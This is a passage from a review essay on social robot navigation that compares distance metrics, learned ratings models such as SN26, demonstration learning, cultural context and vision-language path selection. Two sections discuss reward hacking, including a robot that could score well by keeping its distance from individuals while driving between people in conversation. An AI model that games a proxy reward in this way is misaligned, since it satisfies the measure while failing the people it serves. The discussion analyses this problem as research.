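Both gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation under ordinary behaviour. The term χ² measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the system spends more time in situations that used to be rare. If a set of situations used to take up a fraction p of the system's time and now takes up all of it, with the proportions within the set unchanged, χ² equals 1/p − 1.

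Suppose training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.9, the true goal is certain to improve if those situations made up more than about 16% of the old behaviour. The threshold rises to about 46% with a correlation of 0.4, the minimum strength that *Metrics vs Surveys* required. Below the threshold, comfort might still improve, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The formula applies to scores given moment by moment, whereas people in these studies rated whole runs, so it applies to robots only by analogy.

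A proxy is safe to maximise without limit if raising it can never lower the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, and prove that proxies are almost never unhackable if a system may behave in any way at all. Unless the proxy is equivalent to the true goal, one of the two rewards has to be constant, which makes it useless for training.

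Adding social work to DWA as a cost can reduce social work but make the robot slower and less likely to complete a run. In simulation, Martini and colleagues found that a high social cost could leave the robot stuck in cluttered spaces. In one of their twelve test scenarios, plain DWA completed 90% of runs, with an average time of 14 seconds. With social work added, it completed 40%, with an average time of 53 seconds, while social work per step fell from 0.21 to 0.16. They then trained a network to adjust the weights to the surroundings. Over all twelve scenarios, this raised the success rate from 77% with fixed weights to 89%, while social work per step rose only from 0.14 to 0.15.

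Optimising a proxy sometimes works. In *RESONATE*, MPPI with social work as a cost was people's favourite in four of the eight scenarios and completed every run at the narrow turn. The same cost helped MPPI but hindered the other planner, so a designer cannot predict the effect of adding it from its correlation with comfort.

Research on predicting pedestrians' movements shows the same gap with prediction error. When Stratton and colleagues tested prediction models with people building towers, lower error went with fewer tasks completed by the people and the robot together, although researchers commonly expect lower error to make better robots. They point out that predictions with the same average error can be wrong in different ways. For example, a robot that underestimates someone's speed may try to cross in front of them and block their path.

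Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising behaviour that strays too far from ordinary behaviour. In the traffic simulator, this cut commuting time to about half that of ordinary driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true goal. Both approaches need a sound starting point. For a robot, that could be a planner that people have already encountered and rated. Designers could then change it in small steps and test it with people again.

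### The case for simple metrics

Computing distances is still useful. A program can score thousands of paths overnight, and two laboratories with the same recordings will get the same numbers if they use the same definitions. A survey takes time and money and is hard to repeat exactly. *RESONATE* makes the paths from all 320 runs public, so others can try out new metrics on them without bringing participants back.

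Simple metrics are also good at identifying failures. In *RESONATE*, the robot hit a person in 7 runs and ran out of time in 24, and a planner that often fails in these ways can be rejected without a questionnaire. In the hallway, ranking the planners by average distance gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how safe people felt. *Metrics vs Surveys* recommends metrics for such preliminary screening and regards surveys as the standard for final validation.

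*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* proposes that the field agree on a small core of metrics, including personal space, time-to-collision, clearance and smoothness of velocity. Researchers would first check them in simulation and then compare them with people's ratings. Even without the ratings, a shared core would make papers easier to compare.

Screening misses some failures, such as Wenzel and Probst's simulated robot that never gives way. It also works less well when a planner's designers optimised the metric used to screen it. For example, the robots with a distance of 0.2 metres in their reward learned to pass each other at almost exactly that distance. A good distance score for such a planner is weak evidence that people will like it.

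Distance is therefore more useful for ruling out planners than for choosing among the rest. At the narrow turn, the two planners with the greatest average distance were the two that people rated lowest.

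## Learning norms from demonstrations and ratings

A designer who writes a reward by hand has to guess what people mind and how much. Some researchers instead infer both from demonstrations of how people walk or how they steer a robot. Others infer them from people's ratings of what a robot did.

### From people's paths to a cost

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward or cost that would explain it. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to learn how pedestrians avoid each other. Like Dragan and Srinivasa, they assume that paths become exponentially less likely as their cost rises:

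probability of a set of paths ∝ exp(−(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …))

Each f is a feature, a number the researchers chose to compute from the paths, and each θ is a weight the program learns.

Some features describe how people walk: travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to walls and to other people. Others describe choices, such as which side two people pass on and whether someone walks between members of a group. The program learns the weights like this:

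1. It generates many sets of paths that its current weights make likely.
2. It averages each feature over these paths and over the recorded ones.
3. If the generated walkers come closer together than the real ones did, it raises the weight on closeness. If they stay further apart, it lowers the weight. It treats the other features the same way.
4. It repeats this until the averages match.

Many different costs could explain the same recordings, so the method picks the distribution of paths that assumes the least beyond the matched averages.

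With this method, nobody has to decide how many seconds of delay to accept for each extra centimetre of clearance. The group feature also covers a robot driving between two people who are talking, which circles around individuals miss. But the researchers still decide what the program can take into account. Closeness enters the formula as 1/distance², so a second spent half a metre from someone always counts about six times as much as a second at 1.2 metres, whatever the weight. Anything they left out, such as where people are looking, cannot get a weight. *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate* (Fahad, Chen and Guo, 2018) relaxes the fixed formula by using a neural network as the reward.

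Kretzschmar and colleagues recorded four people walking for an hour between newspaper articles that they had to memorise, which kept their minds off walking. They also used 12 minutes of recordings from a hotel entrance. Ten people then watched animations of paths and judged 79% of the real ones to be human, compared with 68% of those from the learned model and 35% of those from the social force model.

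In a simulated test, the learned model took one person's place in ten hallway encounters with two recorded pedestrians. It kept an average minimum distance of 0.34 metres and never had to stop. A conventional planner needed a safety margin of 0.8 metres to keep a similar distance, and that margin left it blocked 60% of the time. However, the recorded pedestrians had been making room for a person, and they might not have done so as readily for a robot.

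Kretzschmar and colleagues assume that people cooperate so that everyone can reach their goals comfortably, which they say would not hold in an evacuation. A robot that imitates pedestrians also does only as much as a pedestrian would to avoid others, although a hospital visitor could reasonably expect a transport robot to do more. The researchers suggest solving this by having the robot learn from an operator who steers it.

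### Steering a robot by hand

Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, collected such demonstrations on a large scale. Four people, two of whom also wrote the paper, used a joystick to drive a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot around the University of Texas at Austin. They recorded 138 drives totaling 8.7 hours and 25 miles, some of it among football crowds. Each drive is labeled with what happened on it. There are 38 labels for passing a group in conversation, but only six for crossing a queue and six for blind corners.

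Researchers trained a network by behaviour cloning, which copies the driver directly without working out a cost function. From two seconds of sensor data and an ordinary planner's suggested path, the network predicts the driver's path over the next ten metres and the next joystick commands. In a test with 14 people, the robot drove past someone standing in its way and someone walking towards it. On five-point scales, people gave the trained network 4.39 for social compliance and 4.71 for safety, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for the ordinary planner. That planner had no social rules, so the test shows that copying a driver is better than using no social rules, but not how it compares with a hand-written cost function.

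The drivers differed enough that another network could often identify which of two people was driving from ten seconds of data on the same route. It was right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Karnan and colleagues conclude that there is more than one socially compliant way to drive. The network may have relied partly on how each person handled the joystick, and the test used only four drives. But if the styles do differ, copying both drivers may produce an average that neither would choose, such as a path through the middle of a group that one driver would pass on the left and the other on the right.

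A robot trained on the dataset also learns local customs as if they were general. Karnan and colleagues warn that the data come from one city, where people keep right and overtake on the left. The driver walked about two metres behind the robot throughout data collection, so passers-by may have been reacting to the driver as well as the robot.

### What polite driving leaves out

Good demonstrations contain little bad behaviour, which is a problem for a robot that learns only by copying. A careful driver seldom steers the robot within half a metre of a stranger. If the trained robot drifts that close, it has few examples of how to move away. The recordings also do not show how much worse half a metre is than one metre.

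Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, dealt with this by making a robot seek people out. Two small robots on vacuum-cleaner bases drove through university buildings for 75 hours and recorded over 4,000 encounters. For half of the data, the robot's training rewarded it for getting close to people on the way to its goal. Hirose and colleagues used the recordings to train a model that predicts where a person will walk, given what the robot does next. They then used this model to train a robot to disturb people as little as possible:

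disturbance = average over the next eight steps of (person's predicted position if the robot stands still − predicted position if it carries out its plan)²

This needs no example of polite driving, only a good prediction of how people react. Training also penalised the robot for entering a personal space of 0.45 metres, a figure that the researchers set by hand. They tested three robots in 15 runs each, asking people to walk around them:

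| Training | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions with people | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social terms | 12 | 20 | 85 s |
| Both social terms, ordinary recordings | 10 | 8 | 85 s |
| Both social terms, recordings of close encounters | 15 | 1 | 58 s |

The robot trained on ordinary recordings often did nothing to avoid a person who approached it, which supports the idea that a robot needs training on close encounters to learn how to avoid them. In a separate study, 17 people rated the third robot best on all four questions. But Hirose and colleagues added or removed the two social terms together, so the results do not show how much the disturbance term contributed beyond the hand-set radius.

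The formula compares the robot's plan with standing still, so a robot that stops in a doorway causes no disturbance by this measure, even if people have to squeeze past it. The formula can also penalise a robot for being considerate. If someone would step half a metre aside to get round a stationary robot, but the robot pulls over so that they can walk straight on, their path differs from the one the formula treats as undisturbed. Hirose and colleagues mention that the plan could be compared with the robot being absent instead, and describe their formula as a simple version of the principle.

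Even with that change, the measure would cover only how people walk, which was a poor indicator of their comfort in Stratton and colleagues' experiment.

### From scored scenes to a reward

Ratings give a training program a score for both good and bad behaviour, which demonstrations lack. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* lists the lack of rewards as a weakness of SCAND and notes that researchers had not used the dataset for deep reinforcement learning in social navigation.

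*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* describes the first rating datasets for this purpose, SocNav1 and SocNav2. For SocNav1, raters scored still scenes of a robot in a room with objects and people, some of whom were interacting. SocNav2 added short periods of movement and a goal for the robot. Neither dataset included whole journeys or specified the robot's task.

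Kapoor and colleagues used a network trained on such scores as part of a reward in their simulator, SocNavGym. The network gives each moment a score from 1 (no disturbance) to 0 (extreme disturbance), and the reward for an ordinary step becomes:

reward = β × progress towards the goal + δ × (score − 1)

The last term replaces the usual penalty for being too close to someone. Unlike that penalty, it can change with the direction people face and with whether they are interacting. Kapoor and colleagues trained the same kind of robot with each reward in three simulated rooms and tested it in 100 runs per room:

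| Room | Penalty | Any collision | Ran out of time | Distance to closest person | Time outside 0.45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One walker | Distance | 9% | 10% | 2.56 m | 97.9% |
| One walker | Learned | 6% | 26% | 2.53 m | 99.6% |
| Groups | Distance | 2% | 50% | 1.46 m | 99.7% |
| Groups | Learned | 12% | 8% | 1.92 m | 97.3% |
| Groups that form and break up | Distance | 13% | 53% | 1.38 m | 99.8% |
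| Groups that form and break up | Learned | 1% | 4% | 1.74 m | 98.9% |

The clearest change was that the robot got stuck among groups less often. It ran out of time in about half of those runs with the distance penalty, but rarely with the learned one. With the learned penalty, it also stayed further from the closest person. But in the second room the robot collided more often, and its collisions with people rose from none to 6% of runs. In the room with one walker, it ran out of time more often.

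Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned reward makes the robot more socially compliant. Their strongest result is that the total discomfort score fell by more than half in every room, but the robot had trained on that score. The robot also finished much sooner in the rooms with groups, so the score had less time to add up. Its total under the old distance penalty improved too, which is better evidence because the robot had not trained on that penalty. Nobody rated the resulting behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer it.

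### SN26, a metric learned from whole journeys

*Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* trains a metric, SN26, on ratings of complete journeys. The researchers collected 4,427 journeys, 182 with real robots and 4,245 in simulation. Real recordings mostly show good behaviour, so the researchers added worse driving, including dangerous driving that they could only simulate. They increased the total to 7,472 by removing walls from some scenes. In every journey, a robot drives to a goal in a room with sides of 6 to 10 metres.

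Raters saw an overhead video of each journey and a randomly chosen description of the robot's task. They scored the journey on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good"), with "fair" in the middle. The researchers preferred a slider to a few fixed options because it can register smaller differences.

To turn the task descriptions into numbers, they asked a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten questions about each one. The questions included how urgent the task was, how far the robot should keep from people, and how justified it would be in bumping into someone. The model answered each question with a percentile from 0 to 100, relative to other imaginable tasks.

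SN26 is a recurrent network, which reads a journey one step at a time and carries a summary forward. At each step it receives three sets of numbers:

- the robot's position, speed and acceleration relative to its goal
- hand-written measures, such as the distance to the nearest person, collisions, time-to-collision and the number of people within 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres
- the ten numbers that describe the task

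After the last step, the model outputs a score between 0 and 1. On 211 journeys not used in training, this score differed from the rater's by 0.16 on average. On 15 control journeys that many people had rated, it differed from their average score by only 0.05. Much of the larger error may therefore come from differences between individual raters.

The researchers also compared SN26 with common metrics on the 211 test journeys. A linear correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it measures whether journeys with more of one quantity also tend to have more of the other.

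| Metric | Linear correlation with ratings | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.415 | −0.420 |
| Share of intrusions within 0.4 m | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Collisions with objects | −0.387 | −0.365 |
| Reached the goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Minimum time-to-collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
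| Minimum distance to people | 0.009 | 0.397 |
| Minimum distance to objects | −0.006 | 0.100 |
| Path efficiency | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| Total change of heading | 0.049 | 0.035 |

### Why minimum distance gets two different results

Minimum distance seems unrelated to people's opinions of a robot when measured by linear correlation, but by rank correlation it predicts them about as well as collisions do. The paper does not explain this difference. Part of it probably arises because added distance matters less when the robot is already far away. An extra half metre affects opinions a lot when a robot is brushing past someone and hardly at all when it is across the room, so the relationship is not linear.

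That alone would rarely bring a linear correlation down to zero, but a few extreme values could. Suppose five journeys have minimum distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 metres and ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that the linear and rank correlations are both exactly 1. A sixth journey, through an empty room, is rated 0.5, and because there is nobody to measure to, the program enters 50 metres as a placeholder. With that journey included, the linear correlation drops to 0.01, while the rank correlation is still 0.75.

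Something like this may have happened with SN26's data. One of the network's inputs records whether anyone is present, which suggests that some rooms were empty. The two kinds of correlation also differ most for the distances and time-to-collision, which can take very large values, and less for measures with a natural limit, such as collisions and the share of intrusions.

Comparing 0.80 with 0.009 therefore overstates SN26's advantage. By rank, SN26 scores 0.68 and the best single metric scores 0.42. SN26 also combines most of these metrics and learned from the same raters' scores. A fairer comparison would be with a simple weighted sum of the same metrics, fitted to the same ratings, but the paper does not include one.

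### Whose opinion SN26 learned

The researchers kept 22 of the 49 people who rated journeys. They first dropped 15 who had not answered all the control questions. They then checked the remaining 34 with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical answers and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Eight people scored below 0.1 for consistency between their own answers to repeated questions, and six scored below 0.2 for agreement with the average of the more consistent raters. The researchers dropped 12 people at this stage, so two must have failed both tests, and four were excluded only because they disagreed with the others.

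The first test is easy to defend, because someone who gives the same journey very different scores on two occasions adds mostly noise. The second is harder to defend when the purpose is to find out what people expect. The version of kappa used here depends on how far apart two scores are, so a strict rater who marks nearly everything low can fail even if they rank the journeys in the same order as everyone else. A threshold of 0.2 is low, though, and some of the four may have misunderstood the slider.

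People often genuinely disagree about robots, and participants in Walters and colleagues' studies differed widely over how close a robot should come. A filter based on the average would tend to remove the less common view. The researchers have published the raters' scores and demographic details, so others can test how much the filter matters.

SN26's raters also all watched from above, a view that understated the nearest walker's reaction in Agrawal and colleagues' study.

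### What SN26 cannot take into account

SN26 receives the distance to the nearest person but not where that person is, which way they face or whether they are talking to someone. If two journeys differ only in these respects, the network has little information to distinguish them, even though the raters could see at least some of the difference. The network in SocNavGym is less limited in this way because its inputs include interactions between people.

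It also cannot learn which side a robot should pass on, because the program randomly mirrors journeys from left to right during training without changing their scores. This enlarges a small dataset, but it teaches the network that passing on the left is as good as passing on the right.

The researchers tested which inputs matter by removing one group at a time and retraining. Without any removal, the average error was 0.160.

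| Inputs removed | Average error |
|---|---|
| Intrusions into people's space | 0.191 |
| Collisions | 0.190 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.190 |
| Task: importance, comfort and predictability | 0.165 |
| Task: urgency and preferred speed | 0.162 |
| Task: risk, distances and justified bumping | 0.161 |

The task descriptions barely affected the error, which the researchers attribute partly to inconsistent answers from the language model. However, they never removed all the task inputs at once. Urgent tasks are often important too, so the network could probably infer much of a removed input from the others. In staged examples the score did depend on the task, and a robot looking for a fire extinguisher scored close to zero if it drove slowly.

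The paper suggests using SN26 to train robots but leaves this for later work. Such training could lead to the reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues describe. For example, a robot could gain points by keeping its distance from individuals while driving between people in conversation. SN26 also gives its score only at the end of a journey, so the robot would have little information about which movements raised or lowered the score.

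### Predicting impressions from movement and faces

Stopping people to ask for ratings interrupts what they are doing. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the ratings instead. They had 60 people follow a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality. The robot drove towards the destination, spun on the spot or went the wrong way. The simulation paused occasionally so that people could rate how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were, each from 1 to 5.

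The researchers then showed eight-second clips to 100 other people, who guessed the follower's ratings. Some saw only an animation of the follower's face, some saw a map of everyone's movements, and some saw both. A computer program called a random forest made the same guesses from the same data. For competence, the average errors in points were:

| What the guesser had | People | Program | Random guessing |
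|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Movement only | 1.03 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.81 |

People who saw only the follower's face did no better than chance. The program got some information from faces, but movement was much more useful to both people and the program. The map showed the robot's path and goal as well as the follower's movements, so the guesses may have depended more on what the robot did than on how the follower reacted. For example, a robot spinning on the spot looks incompetent regardless of what the follower does.

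For people whose data it had not seen, the program's average F1 score was 0.25 when it predicted exact ratings from five possible answers and 0.62 when it only had to tell low ratings from the rest. If the F1 score is averaged over the possible answers, guessing at random would score about 0.2 with five answers and 0.5 with two, so 0.62 is a modest improvement over guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on 45 passers-by who agreed to follow a real robot at Yale University. The program scored 0.61 for competence when trained on other passers-by and 0.56 when trained in virtual reality. The scores varied widely from person to person, partly because each person gave only about five ratings. The researchers did not use faces in this test because the robot often could not see them. They recommend that designers focus on tracking where people are.

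### Acting on a predicted rating

Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, used the same virtual reality data to choose better movements. They point out that an ordinary prediction model might show that people rate a robot as more competent when they stand close to it. Moving the person closer would not necessarily improve the rating, since people may stay closer because the robot is doing well.

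They therefore drew a causal diagram in which the robot's turning and its progress towards the goal affect how competent it seems, and this in turn affects how the person moves. The program learned only the probabilities from the data. When it predicts a low rating, it looks for the smallest change in the robot's movement that should lead to a high one. In an online test, the changes raised people's ratings of poor behaviour by 83%.

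This is direct evidence that a robot can use predicted ratings to improve real ones. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) aims to take the next step by adapting a real robot's behaviour as it drives. But the poor behaviour in the virtual reality data included spinning and driving the wrong way, which are easier to improve on than a slightly inconsiderate pass in a corridor. Diehl and colleagues also left the other pedestrians out of their model to keep it simple, so the search can find a movement that impresses the person following the robot but cannot account for whether it gets in anyone else's way.

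## Context: when the same motion is right in one place and wrong in another

Context means the facts, other than a robot's path, that change what people expect of the robot. They include the robot's task and its urgency, the place, how crowded it is, whether people there are together, the local culture, and who the robot encounters.

### One pass in twelve situations

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor at 0.8 metres per second, keeps to the right, and passes a person with a gap of 50 centimetres. In the table, the path stays the same and one fact changes at a time.

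| Fact | Most people would probably accept the pass | Many would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The robot is bringing a fire extinguisher | It is returning empty boxes |
| Place | The person is waiting for a lift | The person is on a ladder |
| Crowd density | Everyone is about that close | The rest of the corridor is empty |
| Groups | The person is alone | The person is talking to someone on the robot's other side |
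| Culture | People walk on the right | People walk on the left |
| Other person | An adult who has seen the robot | A small child running about |

The minimum distance could be 50 centimetres in all twelve situations, so this metric cannot distinguish them. SN26 accounts for the task but not the country.

People who steer robots take context into account. In *ACME*, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded people steering robots at eight sites in Singapore, Japan, the United States, Spain and Germany. At the two Japanese sites, the operators walked with a suitcase-shaped robot and pressed a button whenever they said "Excuse me". Often nobody was close to the robot at the time. The operators had made someone change course well ahead, or had cut through the space between people who were interacting. A distance metric would record no intrusion at those moments, although the operators thought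 they had disturbed someone.

### What people expected of a golf cart

*What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, first presented in 2021, varies several of these facts for one vehicle. In the study, 116 people in the United States and Canada saw sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport terminal. Each person imagined being either a pedestrian or a passenger and judged nine situations.

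In one sketch, the cart is stuck behind a pedestrian who has traffic pylons on one side and oncoming people on the other. Most people in the pedestrian role said they would move out of its way, while most passengers wanted the cart to stay behind. In eleven comments, passengers said it should not rely on people making way for it. The pedestrians' reasons for moving included unease at being followed and fear of being hit, and only two mentioned a right of way for the cart. A researcher who only recorded people stepping aside might wrongly conclude that they thought the cart had priority.

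Preferences also depended on how many people were present. When one person met the cart alone, respondents in the pedestrian role had no significant preference for which side it used. In a crowded corridor, they preferred it to use the left and usually cited the road rule that faster traffic keeps left, perhaps because a road is the most similar familiar case.

When the cart crossed a pedestrian's path at a right angle, people thought it was safer for the cart to slow down or stop than to steer around them at the same speed. In Toyota's corridor, where the walker and the robot met head-on, an early move to the side felt safer than slowing or stopping. The two studies differ in many ways besides the angle, but a planner that always swerves or always brakes would probably be wrong in one of these settings. Respondents rated a complete stop both safer and more intelligent than steering around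 a child.

They also thought it less safe for the cart to ask a crowd to let it through than to follow the flow. But Marpally and colleagues' operators in Singapore and Spain played "Excuse me" or "Please give way" through the robot's speaker when people blocked it. The survey's sketches could not show speed, size or how long the cart had been waiting, any of which might make a request seem more reasonable.

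### The other person

In *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024), 70 people judged pictures of robots passing someone. They were undecided about whether one robot had come close enough to disturb the person (an average of 3.02, where 3 was the midpoint), but they disagreed that the same behaviour would be correct if the person were older or a child (2.44). They also agreed that they want others to keep further away than usual when they are angry, but a robot would struggle to detect anger.

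The direction the other person is walking also matters. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) found that people were less comfortable when a robot overtook them than when it passed them from the front.

Their first experiment also suggests that expectations depend on what the robot has just done. A humanoid robot passed 32 walkers at centre-to-centre distances that grew from 50 to 130 centimetres and then shrank again. On the fitted curves, a pass at 50 centimetres scores 4.8 out of 7 for comfort in the growing series and 3.7 in the shrinking one. People who had got used to more room may have minded losing it. But everyone did the two series in the same order, so tiredness or boredom may also have lowered the later ratings.

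### Culture and passing side

According to Marpally and colleagues, people prefer to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India. A robot trained with a fixed keep-right penalty, as in SA-CADRL, would therefore follow the custom in Spain but break it in Japan.

Pedestrians keep right in some areas of Great Britain, where cars keep left, according to *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009). Designers therefore cannot simply have a robot keep to the side on which cars drive. Moussaïd and colleagues regard the preference for one side as a convention, and in their experiments it was much stronger when people had to adjust to each other.

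That would explain why the custom looks weak when someone walks around an object. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), people in Japan walked around a box in a corridor. Of 32 people, 20 went left in the clearest cases and 17 in the weakest. Tossing a coin for each person would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about one time in five.

Crowding can also weaken the custom. People in *Go left or right?* (2019) crossed a circle to the opposite point, and 68.75% of their detours went to the right. In the smaller of two circles, fewer people went right as it became more crowded. Neggers and colleagues found no effect of passing side on comfort, but their walkers had to follow a line on the floor, so they couldn't negotiate which side to pass on.

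Preferred distances also vary between countries. Sorokowska and colleagues (2017) asked 8,943 people in 42 countries how close others should come, and found that age and gender also influenced the answers. The magazine The Psychologist reports that the preferred minimum distance from a stranger during a conversation was about 140 centimetres in Romania and 80 in Argentina.

These figures may not carry over to robots. *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) describes an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. Participants preferred a robot that stayed out of people's intimate zone. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did, while Argentinians answered much like the Americans. Based on the 42-country study, one would have expected Argentinians to accept especially close approaches. But the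 robot was approaching a group, so the two studies measured different things.

Culture is also hard to separate from place. Marpally and colleagues found that people at the same site walked at similar speeds in open areas and corridors, while speeds differed between sites. They conclude that culture and the general character of a location affect speed more than layout does. But one of their Japanese sites was a science museum, where visitors stroll, and all the German recordings were made outdoors.

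### Asking a vision-language model

Nobody can write a rule in advance for every ladder, queue and photograph, so some researchers use a vision-language model, a program trained on large collections of images and text that can answer written questions about a picture. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) describes several ways to use the answers, such as to choose among candidate paths or set the weights in the planner's cost function.

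Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, let the model choose a path. Their system works like this:

1. The robot finds people in its camera image and uses laser measurements to locate them. A neural network predicts where they will walk over the next 2.4 seconds.
2. The program marks obstacles and predicted positions on a cost map. Predictions further ahead add less cost because they are less certain.
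3. An ordinary search would return only the shortest path. The program therefore spreads points across the area between the robot and its goal and searches for a route through each. It merges similar routes and keeps three to six.
4. It draws these routes on the camera image as numbered lines. The model describes each route in a sentence, picks one, and gives a one-sentence reason.
5. By the time the answer arrives, the robot has moved and planned new routes. It follows whichever new route is closest to the chosen one.
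6. A version of ORCA steers towards points along that route and avoids people without waiting for the model.

GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, made good choices but answered too slowly. Fang and colleagues therefore had it choose paths for 4,851 images from SCAND, a set of recordings of people steering robots around Austin, and trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5 7B, to make the same choices. Their instructions to GPT-4o were to follow "common social conventions that most people obey daily". The smaller model was therefore trained on how GPT-4o applied these conventions rather than on how people had steered the robots.

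### Results with people

Fang and colleagues tested the system on a four-legged robot in four staged scenes: a person on a ladder wiping a glass wall, two people talking as they walked, a photographer with a model, and a queue at a vending machine. For each scene, the researchers decided what the robot should do and drew a zone it should stay out of. They ran each planner three times per scene. The table gives average times for four of the six planners in two of the scenes.

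| Planner | Ladder: time to goal | Ladder: time in zone | Talking pair: time to goal | Talking pair: time in zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' system | 28.5 s | 0 s | 28.5 s | 0 s |
| VLM-Social-Nav (a model picks the next action) | 32.2 s | 0.7 s | Not reached in 90 s | 0 s |
| GSON (a model identifies groups) | 30.4 s | 8.3 s | 38.3 s | 1.4 s |
| AttnGraph (reinforcement learning) | 29.1 s | 5.7 s | Not reached in 90 s | 0 s |

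GSON detects groups, so nothing in its design would make it give a lone person on a ladder extra room. AttnGraph hit the ladder. VLM-Social-Nav stayed out of the talking pair's zone but stopped and turned on the spot in front of another pedestrian, which a measure of time spent in the zone does not capture.

The people in the scenes were following instructions, and nobody rated the runs. To rely less on subjective surveys, the researchers measured how long the robot interrupted an activity. The results show that the robot did what the researchers considered proper. Few people would dispute their judgment about a ladder or a queue, but the results are less informative about situations where people disagree on what is proper.

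The ordinary planner also contributed to this result by avoiding many rude paths before the model received any. In a separate test, 39% of the planner's candidate paths cut through a group when it made no predictions, compared with 9% when it predicted 2.4 seconds ahead.

Before building the system, Fang and colleagues compared a model's choices with those of 54 people. Each still image had three or four paths drawn on it, and the researchers queried the model 12 times per image. In most images, the model's two most frequent choices matched the paths that people mainly chose. This is a lenient test, because picking two paths at random would include the most popular one at least half the time. The researchers also asked people to pick the path that fitted their own walking preference while respecting social norms, so the answers reflect both preference and norms.

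### How well the models read a scene

Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, tested whether such models understand what is happening around a robot. They took 60 clips of 2.5 seconds from SCAND and wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they moved, and how they and the robot affected each other. At least five people answered the questions about each clip. The score is:

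probability of agreement = average, over all questions, of the share of people who gave the same answer

If three out of five people chose an answer, a model that chose it too would score 0.6 on that question. People disagreed often enough that a model that always gave the most popular answer would score only 0.74.

| Who answered | All questions | Positions | Movement | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
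| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini, the best model | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The best model matched people's answers slightly more often than people matched each other's, but simple rules did even better. The rules used people's tracked positions directly, while the models had to extract them from annotated images. The questions are also mostly about what is happening, so a high score would not show that a model can identify what the robot should do.

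*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing norms. It has 1,853 questions about videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint, such as one of a hiker whose companion is stuck in mud. The model picks the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it. The best model got both right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More than 70% of the errors came from faulty reasoning about norms, and fewer than a quarter from misreading the picture. The human score is high partly because the researchers kept only questions with an agreed answer.

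Both tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do. *STARS* (2026) evaluates the SocialNav-SUB models' saved answers instead of running the models again. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) includes the newer Gemini 3 Pro but uses videos of general social situations. On its questions about what would have happened if something had been different, people scored 88% and the best model 62%. A planner has to solve a similar problem to predict how someone would react to a different path.

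### Written manners and unwritten distances

These models are attractive because they have learned from a great deal of writing about manners. A model can identify that someone is posing for a photograph and that walking through the shot is rude, although no roboticist programmed either fact. An operator could also describe the task or the country in words instead of adding terms to a cost function.

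The norms that matter in a corridor are seldom written down. People write that it is rude to jump a queue, but rarely how early to move aside for a stranger. Rezaei and colleagues note that the web data models learn from contains few examples of reasoning about physical norms. When Fang and colleagues asked a model to draw a path itself, it often drew a straight line to the goal without going around people or obstacles. Their system uses the model's knowledge only to choose between routes, and the planner sets the exact distances.

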